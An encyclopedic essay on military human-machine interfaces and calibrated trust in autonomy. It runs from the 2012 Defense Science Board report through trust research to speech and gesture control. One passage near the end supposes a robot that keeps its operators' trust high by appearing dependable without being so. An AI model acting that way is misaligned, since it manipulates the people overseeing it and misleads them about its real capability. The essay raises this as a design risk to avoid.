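# Natural user interfaces and trusted human-system collaboration in military autonomy

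## The 2012 recommendation and what it asked for

Natural user interfaces and trusted human-system collaboration form a single research goal in military robotics. A natural user interface lets a person control a machine by ordinary means such as speech, gesture or touch, instead of specialised menus and codes. In trusted human-system collaboration, people and machines share the work of a mission, and the people have good reason to rely on the machines. The wording comes from the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of independent advisers to the Pentagon. The task force listed the goal first among four areas where it wanted the armed services to coordinate research. The others were perception in a complex battle space, large teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and the testing of autonomous systems.

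An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. American forces had come to depend on these vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan, mainly for aerial surveillance and dealing with roadside bombs. The Pentagon had asked the task force where it could use autonomy more aggressively and what obstacles it faced.

### Autonomy and the people who supervise it

In engineering, the word "autonomy" first described the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulated a steam engine. The Defense Science Board used the word in a similarly modest sense, defining autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries," self-governing. Under this definition, autonomy belongs to single functions, so an aircraft can hold its course by itself while a person points its camera. Designers set the limits of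 that autonomy in the software, and a person supervises it at some level.

Suppose one operator has two uncrewed aircraft, an uncrewed boat and a ground vehicle to search a stretch of coastline for a small boat that landed overnight. Nobody can steer four vehicles at once, so the operator gives each one a goal, watches its progress and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, and it is a different job from piloting. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, published by War on the Rocks, a test pilot described flight trials of collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force wants as wingmen for its fighters. The pilot wrote that the hardest part was the moment when one keystroke turned a pilot into a supervisor.

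Whether the operator on the coast can cope depends a good deal on workload and situation awareness. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and effort. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The operator has to notice that the boat has stopped, work out that it has lost its radio link, and foresee that one cove will still be unsearched at dusk. In *Autonomous Horizons*, a briefing from his time as the Air Force's chief scientist, Greg Zacharias stressed that people need this awareness of the machine's status, current goal and next action as well as of the world around it.

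Automation can damage that awareness. People who only watch a process tend to lose track of it and are then slow to detect and diagnose faults. Automation also does not reliably reduce workload. Zacharias cited Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation helps least when workload is highest, and Wiener's 1985 report that pilots, each responsible for only one aircraft, found their workload the same or higher in the critical phases of flight.

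### Why proven autonomy sat unused

The services already had useful autonomy but were not making full use of it. Software could take off and land an aircraft, plan a path, follow a series of map positions and fly home when the radio link failed, but only some fleets used these functions. For example, two people often operated each small aircraft that soldiers used in the field, one flying it and the other watching raw video. The Defense Science Board judged that software on an ordinary laptop of the time could do much better. A soldier would name a kind of object and a region, and the software would plan the flight around the terrain and the camera's field of view, then raise an alert when something matched. One part-time operator could then handle several aircraft.

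The task force attributed the waste to how the vehicles were fielded. Urgent wartime demand led the services to ship prototypes before deciding how to use them or properly training the troops. No uncrewed autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before its release. Troops often learned to use the machines in combat. They found uses the designers had not foreseen, some very valuable, such as arming surveillance aircraft. The software was often brittle outside the conditions it was built for.

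The services made up the difference by adding people. Planners had expected to keep 20 surveillance orbits in the air, but demand rose to 85, day and night, and a single combat air patrol could take 170 people to support. The Predator, an aircraft that crews flew remotely from as far away as the United States, collected so much data that the force needed 30 percent more analysts to sort it, and only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Training was also uneven, with the Air Force taking ten months to train a Predator crew member and the Army taking three for the same position.

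According to the task force, all this amounted, for commanders and operators, to a lack of trust that the autonomous functions would work as intended in every situation. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is softer than the evidence on staffing. The task force worked largely from briefings, site visits and existing research, and it asked researchers to develop a method for measuring a user's trust. If the machines were brittle and had not been properly tested, some of the distrust was sound judgement. The task force also recommended training "that explicitly build[s] trust", which would help only where a machine was trustworthy. It recognised the opposite danger too, and listed excessive trust in uncrewed vehicles among its warning signs.

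### Working through a robot or handing it the job

The kind of trust an operator needs depends on how the work is divided between person and machine. The Defense Science Board distinguished between two arrangements, remote presence and taskable agents. In remote presence, a person sees and acts at a distance through the vehicle in real time, as when the operator drives the ground vehicle up to a boathouse and peers under the door. People stay in the loop partly because computer vision has limits, but also because they may spot something that nobody thought to program the machine to look for. The machine compensates for the operator's narrowed view and takes over the distracting parts of the driving.

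An operator gives a taskable agent a whole mission. For example, the operator sends an aircraft to photograph ten miles of shore, does other work, and looks at the results when it returns. The two interact less, but each interaction matters more, because the operator must delegate correctly, confirm that the machine has the full intent, and later fit its findings into the larger picture. The task force called trust a major factor in whether people adopt such agents, which makes sense, since the operator has nothing to observe for most of the mission.

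The choice between the two styles should depend on the mission. A covert vehicle that spends weeks out of contact has to be a taskable agent, while a special forces team may want constant watch over its surroundings. The task force found a habit of treating vehicles as either fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled, with human involvement as a stopgap until the software improved. This habit led people to overlook much useful assistance between those extremes, such as guarded motion, in which a person steers and the machine prevents collisions, or software that marks a suspicious shape on the video for a person to judge. It also encouraged optimistic staffing plans and a comparison between drone operators and air traffic controllers that the task force rejected as a fallacy.

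### The missing interfaces

Most research on human-robot interaction in 2012 concerned robots that assist or entertain people. The task force thought that military vehicles would need dedicated funding, and it named four gaps in natural interfaces and trusted collaboration:

- Controls that people can learn quickly on machines with many degrees of freedom, and that still serve them when they become expert. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving. A ground vehicle with a jointed arm has several in the arm alone.
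- Displays and sensor positions that fit human perception. A person standing on the beach takes in the scene at a glance. The same person looking through a low, narrow camera has to reason it out, slowly and with more mistakes.
- Visibility of what the vehicle is doing and why, in relation to the mission. If one of the aircraft turns inland, the operator should be able to tell whether it is following a lead, avoiding weather or malfunctioning.
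- Dialogue by natural means, especially language and gesture.

Better displays alone would not close these gaps. The Defense Science Board complained that developers had treated the operator's understanding of the vehicle and its surroundings as a display problem, even though a display cannot show information the sensors did not collect.

The task force knew of no uncrewed vehicle that accepted instructions in natural language. The commercial products it pointed to, Apple's Siri and Microsoft's SYNC for cars, suggested that only simple interfaces with a small vocabulary were feasible. To follow an order like "search the cove past the lighthouse, then come back along the beach", a machine has to connect "lighthouse" with a shape in its camera, work out what "past" means from where it is, turn the sentence into a sequence of actions, and ask when it is unsure. Each of those steps was an open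 research problem. The task force also granted that ordinary graphical screens were often more effective, and saw the strongest case for language where the user's hands were busy, as a soldier's on patrol usually are.

Natural communication is of little use if nobody can anticipate the machine's behaviour, so the task force listed three further gaps alongside the four. Designers lacked prescriptive models of human-robot interaction from which they could derive design criteria and test procedures; most studies only described what had happened. Designers also lacked a model of what operators and decision makers need to know about a system to keep trusting its outcomes. Finally, the Pentagon had no affordable way to collect data on how troops used the vehicles in the field, including when they chose to switch the autonomous functions on. Without that data, nobody could check whether better interfaces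 changed anything.

### The case against levels of autonomy

Much of the Pentagon's planning at the time divided autonomy into levels, ranging from a person making every decision to the computer making every decision. Engineers measured progress by the level they had reached, and the services had spent considerable time and money defining the levels. The idea went back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose early work for NASA provided terms for describing how a person and a machine were sharing control at a given moment. Later planners used those terms to lay out a development schedule.

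In 2012 the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to stop trying to define levels of autonomy. Many functions run at the same time during a mission, and people and computers can divide each one differently. An aircraft patrolling the coast may hold its altitude without help, fly a search pattern that the operator has approved, and leave the operator to identify every vessel, which puts it at several levels at once. The division changes again when the weather worsens or the radio link drops. An engineer therefore learns very little about what to build from a single number for the whole vehicle.

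The ladder also led teams trying to reach the next level to add functions to the machine while neglecting the tools that would show operators whether it was working on the right priorities. The task force held that no one could trust the system without those tools. Extra staff then had to do whatever the machine could not. The scale also fed commanders' fears of machines that nobody controls, because it put full autonomy at the top.

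In place of levels the task force proposed that designers examine every system from three sides. They should ask whom a function serves, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander. They should ask how the division of labour shifts between launch, the main part of the mission and recovery. And they should state what the whole system gives up in return for each gain. The costs fall under five trade-offs:

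| Trade-off | What autonomy can add | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance against resilience | Precise results in situations the designers understood | Brittleness in new ones |
| Efficiency against thoroughness | Economical use of computing power | The system stays locked into a plan that no longer fits |
| Central against distributed control | Decisions at the right level of command | Coordination becomes expensive |
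| Local against global view | Detail at the scale the user wants | Too much data, slower decisions |
| Short-term against long-term goals | Risk management that suits the mission, which builds trust | Collaboration breaks down |

This is a convincing criticism of roadmaps, but a weaker one of levels as a way to describe who is doing what at a given moment, which the task force itself said was the original scheme's only purpose. The term "levels" remained in use. Zacharias recommended levels of autonomy that could shift over time, and Kearns (2018), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, still listed "flexible levels of autonomy" as a goal. Both used the term for a division of labour that changes during the mission, which is close to what the task force had wanted.

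### From the recommendation to the research programmes

The Pentagon took up the research priorities through its Autonomy Community of Interest, a group that coordinates work on autonomy across the services. Its four technical areas followed the four recommendations of 2012, and the one covering natural interfaces and trust was called Human/Autonomous System Interaction and Collaboration. Jon Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) put the year's budget for all four at $149 million. The task force had spoken of building trust, but Bornstein set the goal of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system deserves. His list of hard problems included natural two-way communication, understanding the commander's intent, and transparency, the ability to see what a teammate is doing.

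Three years later Kearns reported about $520 million. That figure included "ancillary" programmes as well as primary ones, so it does not show that the core effort had more than tripled. The goals for human interaction had grown to include graceful handovers of authority and learning as a team. Autonomy was now defined as a computational capability for intelligent behaviour that greatly reduces the need for human intervention. This definition shifted the focus back to the machine, although it also mentioned effective interaction with people.

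Kearns also described a test that resembles the coastal search. The United States and its allies were developing Allied IMPACT, a control system for operations in coastal waters. In one trial, real small aircraft worked with simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. The trial could show that the software was able to coordinate a mixed team, but it left out much of what goes wrong with real boats and ground vehicles.

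By March 2025 the Human Systems Community of Interest, a sister group concerned with human performance, had included the same goal in its programme. Patrick Mason (2025), in *Human Systems CoI*, gave the group's work on interfaces the motto "Effective, Natural Human-Machine Teaming". *HSCoI Sub Areas* (Uhl et al., 2025), presented at the same conference, listed remaining needs that included robust and reliable natural language interfaces, ways to measure how well people and machines perform together, and transparency that adjusts to the situation. Most of these needs resemble items on the 2012 list.

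The goal has since lost its separate place among the Pentagon's top priorities. In November 2025 the department cut its critical technology areas from 14 to six, and McKenzie (2025) reported in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* that "human-machine interfaces" and "trusted AI and autonomy" were among the headings dropped. However, Breaking Defense (2025) expected parts of the interface research to continue under the new heading of applied AI, and a Pentagon spokesman said that investment outside the six areas would go on. In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that it would merge the board behind the 2012 report into a new Science and Technology Innovation Board. In September 2026, Tucker (2026) reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force would still need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and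 operators were comfortable with AI agents.

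## How operators come to trust a machine, and when they should

The Defense Science Board blamed a lack of trust for autonomous capabilities going unused in 2012. In everyday speech, "trust" can mean three different things. Trust itself is an attitude, the operator's expectation that a machine will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and important. Trustworthiness is how well the machine performs and stays within its limits, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliance is the operator's behavior, either accepting the machine's advice or leaving it to act.

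In 2007 the American military sent a robot called SWORD to Iraq to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to act safely. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, compare this case with that of a bomb disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts. Both groups probably judged well, since SWORD's unexpected movements were a real fault and Sgt. Talon was very good at disposing of bombs. A general campaign to raise trust in robots would have done little for the bomb disposal unit and might have put the soldiers with SWORD in danger.

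### From attitude to action

Much of the field still works from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that applied research on trust between people to trust in machines. The review distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can prevent trust from leading to reliance.

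Judging an operator's trust in automation only by when they switch it on can be misleading. The operator searching the coast with four vehicles may trust the boat's route planner but still steer by hand, because entering the search area into the planner would take longer than searching it. On a busy night, the same operator may leave a planner they doubt running because the aircraft need attention.

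Operators can err by misusing automation or by disusing it. Misuse means relying on automation where reliance is not warranted. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Disuse means rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

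### What trust rests on

Lee and See identified three kinds of information that support trust in a machine: performance, process and purpose.

Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it does it. The operator on the coast might trust an aircraft because it found the target in nine of its last ten practice searches.

Process is how the machine works. An operator who knows that the aircraft picks out boats by their heat can see why it does well over cold water and badly over sand that has been in the sun all day.

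Purpose covers why the designers built the machine and whether they intended it for the present job. An aircraft designed to find fishing vessels at sea may have a good record and use a method the operator understands, but still be the wrong choice for finding a dinghy hidden under a net.

People use what they know of a machine's performance, method or purpose to guess at the others. A good record suggests a sound method, and a known purpose suggests what the method must be. Trust suffers when these guesses conflict with each other or with what the machine then does. Lee and See also reported that trust based on several of these tends to be stable, whereas trust based on only one can be volatile. This is a problem for troops who first meet a machine in combat, as many did in Iraq and Afghanistan. They have little to go on but its recent performance, so a single bad day can remove most of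 their reason to use it.

Operators have expectations of a machine before they first use it, formed by its reputation, gossip and their experience with other machines. In one of the experiments in the review, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

People who are disposed to trust automation may be better at noticing when it fails. Lee and See described an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. They suggested that trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can actually do, but said this needed more research. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid selecting operators for their suspicion of machines.

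### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is appropriate when it matches the machine's capability, and Lee and See described several ways in which the match can fail.

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the machine's capability overall. Suppose an aircraft finds twelve boats in twenty. An operator who expects it to find nineteen overtrusts it, and one who expects it to find five undertrusts it, which Lee and See called distrust.

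Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between degrees of capability. If a software update raises the aircraft's detection rate from 60 to 95 percent but the operator's confidence rises only from six out of ten to seven, the operator's trust has low resolution.

Functional specificity is the degree to which an operator trusts each of a machine's functions separately. An operator may rightly trust an aircraft to hold its altitude but doubt its identification of vessels. With low functional specificity, the operator makes a single judgement about the whole aircraft, which is bound to be wrong about some part of it.

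Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability as they happen. When fog covers the beach, trust in the camera should drop within minutes, and it should recover when the fog lifts. An operator who judges the camera only by its average performance over the season will trust it too much in fog and too little in clear air.

Some evidence suggests that military operators can judge similar machines separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* described research in which fighter pilots worked with several uncrewed aircraft, one of them unreliable. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said they had found no sign that a bad experience with one aircraft worsened the pilots' view of similar ones. The unreliable aircraft did take more effort, since the pilots had to watch it. Lyons also cautioned that this was a single study that needed replication.

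### When a check is worth its cost

A well-calibrated operator knows how often to expect a mistake, but still has to decide whether to look for one. Suppose the software reports that a cove is empty. The operator can accept the report or go through the video. Four quantities matter:

- p, the machine's accuracy, meaning the probability that its report is right
- d, the chance that a check catches an error if there is one
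- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- C, the cost of checking

If the operator accepts the report, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If the operator checks it, the cost C is certain, and some errors still get through, so the expected total is C + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the better choice when its total is lower, which after cancelling the common terms gives:

(1 − p) × d × L > C

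The left side is the loss that a check can expect to prevent. Let an overlooked boat cost 100 minutes of extra searching, and let a look at the video catch 80 percent of errors, so that L = 100 and d = 0.8. The most that a check may cost then depends on the machine's accuracy:

| Accuracy of the machine (p) | Most a check may cost, in minutes |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.08 |

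Raising a machine's accuracy from 95 to 99 percent cuts its errors to a fifth, and the time worth spending on each check falls by the same factor. A three-minute look at the video that makes sense at 95 percent is wasteful at 99.

The stakes matter as much as the machine's accuracy. If an error would lose 10,000 minutes instead of 100, a check on the 99 percent machine is worth making if it takes up to 80 minutes. An operator can therefore be right to verify every report from an excellent machine and accept a mediocre machine's reports unchecked, if the excellent machine's errors would do much more harm. Deciding whether to check requires the other three quantities as well as the level of trust.

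Temporal specificity matters in practice because operators also need to judge software by its accuracy in the case at hand. Software that is right 99 percent of the time over a season might be right only 80 percent of the time at dusk. An operator who relies on the average at dusk will skip a one-minute check that is worth sixteen minutes.

The rule omits three things. First, a check can make matters worse, because people sometimes overrule correct answers. If a check has a 1 percent chance of overturning a correct report, and that mistake also wastes 100 minutes, then at 99 percent accuracy checking adds an expected loss of 0.99 minutes and prevents only 0.8, so even a check that took no time would do harm. Second, early checks help the operator of a new machine estimate p, which makes them worth more time than the formula allows. Third, d tends to fall when people monitor a machine that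 is nearly always right, which is part of the problem of automation bias.

### What predicts trust in robots

What actually changes people's trust is a separate question from what they should base it on. Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010 and found 21 sets of results that they could combine, ten correlational and eleven experimental. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely trust and some other factor vary together. For experiments they used Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average trust in units of standard deviation. This d is unrelated to the d in the checking rule. By convention, an r of 0.25 or a d of 0.5 is a medium effect.

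The robot's performance, including its reliability and false alarm rate, had the strongest association with trust, while characteristics of the person had almost no association. Hancock and colleagues warned that too few studies had examined people's characteristics to conclude that they don't matter. The experimental figure for performance was itself based on only two studies.

Hancock's group later repeated the analysis with newer literature. *Evolving Trust in Robots* kept the three broad categories of robot, person and context, and identified further significant predictors in each. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults and assistive robots, the update found that the robot's performance and attributes still had the most influence on trust, but that personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots also mattered.

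Kalluri (2026) lists the updated effect sizes in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*. They call for some caution because Kalluri gives the number of studies behind them as 69 in one place and 142 in another.

| Factor | 2011, correlation (r) | 2011, experiments (Cohen's d) | Update, correlation (r), as Kalluri gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
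| Robot's attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Person | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| Environment, including team and task | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.27 |

The prominence of performance is reassuring because it means people respond to something relevant. The figures for attributes are harder to interpret. In 2011 these were features such as the robot's personality, its closeness to the person and its resemblance to a human. They showed no correlation with trust but had a sizeable effect in experiments. Kalluri's list of attributes also includes transparency and predictability, so the later 0.45 does not measure the same thing. If a friendly face raises trust, it does so without making the robot better at its job, and a designer can use it to produce overtrust.

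Both analyses explain how much people trust robots, but not how well that trust matches the robots' capability, which is what a commander needs to know. Hancock and colleagues acknowledged this gap and asked for research comparing perceptions with actual capabilities. They also noted that nearly all the studies had asked people about their trust only once, after a single interaction, so the results show little about how trust grows or what people do when they have something to lose.

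### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

A fighter pilot who is disoriented, or who has lost consciousness in a hard turn, can fly a sound aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force and its partners spent three decades developing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 when a crash is imminent, pulls it clear of the ground and returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which were prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot.

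Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so it saves only those who leave it on. Its designers worked from three principles in strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots will turn the system off if it interrupts low flying that they have under control.

In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) described how the Auto-GCAS engineers prevented needless activations. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance activation by height above the ground, but the Auto-GCAS team defined it by time. In flight tests, pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the engineers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

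The tests identified the point after which a pilot no longer regards an automatic recovery as premature, and the last point at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up will still clear the ground. The nuisance budget is the interval between them, when the software can act without annoying the pilot or hitting the ground. The recovery must therefore be late and aggressive, because a gentle one would have to start earlier, while the pilot still felt in control.

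Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The most important reason the pilots trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. They also valued the reliability they had seen in testing. The designers had aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kind of crashes that had happened in the past. The recovery manoeuvre also increased the pilots' trust, because the aircraft levels its wings and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, as pilots learn to do themselves. So did a pair of chevrons on the pilot's display, which move together as a recovery approaches so that the pilot can anticipate it.

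The pilots first worried that an automatic system would interfere with their flying, but they became much more accepting as they gained experience and tests settled that worry. Seeing the system work was a key part of gaining their trust. In Lee and See's terms, the pilots had evidence of its performance, could follow its process through the chevrons, and knew that its purpose was to save them only when they could not save themselves.

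These are the recollections of a few people in an unusual job, and the research team included a member of the test force at Edwards. Squadron pilots get much less first-hand evidence, since most will never need the system. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) looked beyond test flying in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewing Air Force F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. By then, pilots could also draw on other people's experience. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* noted the first F-16 save credited to the system, which kept the aircraft from hitting the ground in Syria.

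Lyons and colleagues warned that a pilot who believes Auto-GCAS will always step in may fly more recklessly, or use it as a combat tool. The chevrons could make this worse by helping pilots judge exactly how close to the ground they can fly. The system's safety case assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had it. If they take more risks, even well-informed pilots with a reliable system could be less safe than the crash statistics suggest.

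### The robot in the smoke

The test pilots had time to form a view of their machine. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes an experiment with people who had very little time.

Researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. While each volunteer filled in a survey in the conference room, the researchers pumped artificial smoke into the hallway and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing away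 from the marked exit they had come in through and towards another at the back of the building.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that every volunteer followed a robot in an emergency, however badly it had performed before. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

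Robinette had expected the opposite, based on earlier results. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found that a single failure by a robot guide significantly reduced trust. In the team's earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people also distrusted a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* in The Christian Science Monitor quotes their remark that people seemed ready to believe in the robot's stated purpose, displayed on a sign on its side, even after seeing it fail.

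The result is somewhat weaker evidence of trust than it seems. Following a robot shows reliance, and people may rely on something they do not much trust when the alternatives look worse. The way back to the familiar exit led through a smoke-filled hallway, so a robot pointing elsewhere was not obviously wrong. Some volunteers may also have felt safe because they were in a university building. These doubts apply much less to the dark, blocked room, where people could see that the directions were bad.

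Later research has produced similar findings. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people in a simulated building had to choose between following a robot and following the crowd, and explanations from the robot made them more likely to follow it. Wagner (2024) concluded in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not. None of this research involved trained operators, who know their machines better but also work under more pressure. The main lesson for them is that the interface needs to remind them of a machine's past faults at the moment of decision, because a fault seen last week may have little influence on a decision that has to be made in seconds.

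### Trust after a failure

Outside emergencies, trust usually falls quickly after a failure and returns slowly. Kalluri cites the updated meta-analysis as finding that a failure lowers trust about 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. Some of this difference is reasonable, because if a machine is supposed to be right 99 times in 100, operators learn more from a failure than from another success.

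Engineers and psychologists have tried to restore trust in different ways. One is to have the machine apologise, which aims to make it seem well-meaning. *Between Fear and Trust* cites an experiment by Cameron and colleagues in which people trusted a robot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it apologised for its mistakes and showed more positive emotion. An apology seems the least useful method on a military vehicle, because it gives the operator no information about whether the fault will recur.

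An explanation addresses process, and it can help if it is true and specific. Suppose the boat stopped because seaweed had blocked its cooling intake. An operator who learns this can keep trusting the boat in open water and withdraw trust near the kelp, which is better than losing a little confidence in it everywhere. Timing also seems to matter. Kalluri reports a finding by Tower and Brooks that robots that admitted a failure before anyone asked kept 41 percent more trust than robots that explained it afterwards. But the evacuation study by Nayyar and colleagues shows that an explanation can by itself increase compliance, and people may comply with a bad instruction as readily as with a good one.

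Esterwood and Robert, whose work Kalluri summarises, compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises as ways for a robot to repair trust. After three violations, none of them fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Commanders should want this limit, because a robot that could regain trust through words alone after repeated failures would be more dangerous.

Renewed good performance gives operators evidence that words don't, but it takes more of it than people tend to think. Kalluri cites research by Desai and colleagues in which operators matched their trust to a robot's reliability within about 20 interactions. But a machine that still fails one time in ten after a repair has about a 12 percent chance of completing 20 missions without a fault (0.9^20), so 20 flawless missions are weaker evidence than they may well feel. To be 95 percent confident that the failure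 rate is below 1 percent, an operator would need about 300 successes in a row. Few units will ever see that many from one vehicle, so they have to use evidence from test records and other units.

Distrust can also persist because soldiers who leave a robot in its box never see it succeed. Hancock and colleagues knew of several military robots that went unused because they had a bad reputation or seemed complex. The Auto-GCAS pilots avoided this problem because flight tests let them watch the system work before their lives depended on it. Similar demonstrations, with failures included, are probably the best remedy for undeserved distrust.

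### Whether raising trust is the right aim

Officials and manufacturers still commonly speak of trust as something to build. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reported on a counter-drone panel at which Michael Hiatt, technology chief at the weapons maker Epirus, described the challenge as "putting that work in and building that trust." Hiatt had a product to sell, but the argument deserves an answer. When many drones attack at once and a crew has seconds to respond, hesitating over a weapon that works can be fatal. Under the checking rule, that danger weighs heavily against stopping to check.

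Raising operators' trust in a machine helps only when they trust it less than it deserves. If they already trust it too much, raising trust further makes things worse, yet the increase looks equally like success in both cases. This is also true in urgent situations. Nobody will be able to examine a weapon's judgement at the time, which is a reason to establish its accuracy beforehand.

Kalluri's computer simulation, which had no human participants, gives an extreme example of trust being a poor guide to performance. It modelled teams of two to ten people and robots whose trust rose and fell according to fixed rules. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust, 73.2, and the lowest rate of task success, 33.4 percent. A scenario in which trust was recovering from damage had the lowest trust, 38.2, and the highest productivity.

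It is uncertain how far real teams behave like this. The simulation reproduced the effect sizes of the updated meta-analysis for only four of eight categories of predictor. It also failed to reproduce the usual pattern in which failures affect trust more than successes do, which Kalluri attributes to repair mechanisms that stayed active throughout. Those mechanisms may have kept trust in the bad robot higher than it would be among real people. The logical point that trust may not match capability still holds, and the evacuation experiment supports it with real people. Assessing whether a team is healthy therefore requires measuring the gap between the two.

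Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a different target. They want trust to be "good enough" for the task at hand, which they call satisficing, and they point out that the amount required changes during a mission. A team may have enough trust to let a robot search a building, and too little to let it choose between watching a target and helping a civilian to get out. They describe three possible responses when trust and the task do not fit:

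- raise trust, by repairing it or building it up
- dampen it, if the robot's capabilities are becoming a poor match for the task
- lower the trust that the task requires, by giving a person more control over the robot

The last of these is the most useful addition because it changes the work without requiring the operator to change their opinion. If the operator on the coast doubts that the boat can steer among rocks, they can take the helm for ten minutes and give it back in open water. Webb and Hunt recommend that teams agree before the mission on when control will switch and who will be responsible.

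Their conceptual framework has the robot estimate its teammates' trust during the mission, for example from how closely people and robots synchronise their movements, and adapt its behaviour in response. A robot designed to keep that estimate at a set level could do so by appearing dependable, which is easier than being dependable. It would be safer for the robot to compare the estimate with its measured capability under the present conditions and correct a mismatch by telling the operator what has changed. In the fog over the beach, it would report that the camera now misses four boats in ten and let the operator decide what to check.

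## Speech, gesture, touch and headsets as control channels

When fog closes in, the operator on the coast may want the boat to take over the search from the aircraft. A sensor picks up the operator's speech, gesture or touch, and software matches it to words or commands. Working out what the order requires of the boat comes later. That is harder, and it depends on the software having recognized the order correctly.

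Troops in combat want their hands on a weapon rather than a keyboard and their eyes on their surroundings, and most people talk faster than they type, as Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* noted in January 2026. In 2012, the Defense Science Board had described a missed opportunity for soldiers on foot to control vehicles in a "heads up, hands free mode", which it expected to lower their workload and help them survive. Research was slow to follow, and the Department of Defense's research roadmap *Human Machine Interfaces (HMI) Critical Technology Area (CTA)* (2025) contrasted the effort going into autonomous robots with the "near zero" effort going into how people would control several of them in the field without using their hands.

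### How each channel works

A speech recogniser turns sound into text. A microphone converts the sound into an electrical signal, and software cuts the signal into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy in each slice at different pitches. A statistical model then estimates which words most probably produced the pattern. Older systems first identified phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and looked them up in a dictionary. Many newer ones use a single neural network to convert sound directly into text.

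Speech control leaves the user's hands and eyes free, but it fails amid engine noise, wind and gunfire. It can also fail when the speaker is breathless or frightened, because the voice then differs from the recordings that trained the model. Accents cause similar problems, which is why the Naval Research Laboratory has studied differences in pronunciation, according to Strachan in *Team Players*. Soldiers who have to stay silent cannot use speech control. *Field experiments using SPEAR* describes a system from Think-A-Move that reduces outside noise by picking up the user's voice inside the ear canal.

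Gesture recognition uses cameras, motion sensors in a glove or electrodes on the forearm. In *Fly Like This*, Chandarana, Meszaros and colleagues (2017) used a small desktop device whose three infrared cameras cover about eight cubic feet. It tracked the user's palm for three seconds. Software reduced the track to a few numbers describing its shape and direction, and a classifier trained on examples chose the closest of twelve movements, such as a circle, a spiral or a straight line to the left.

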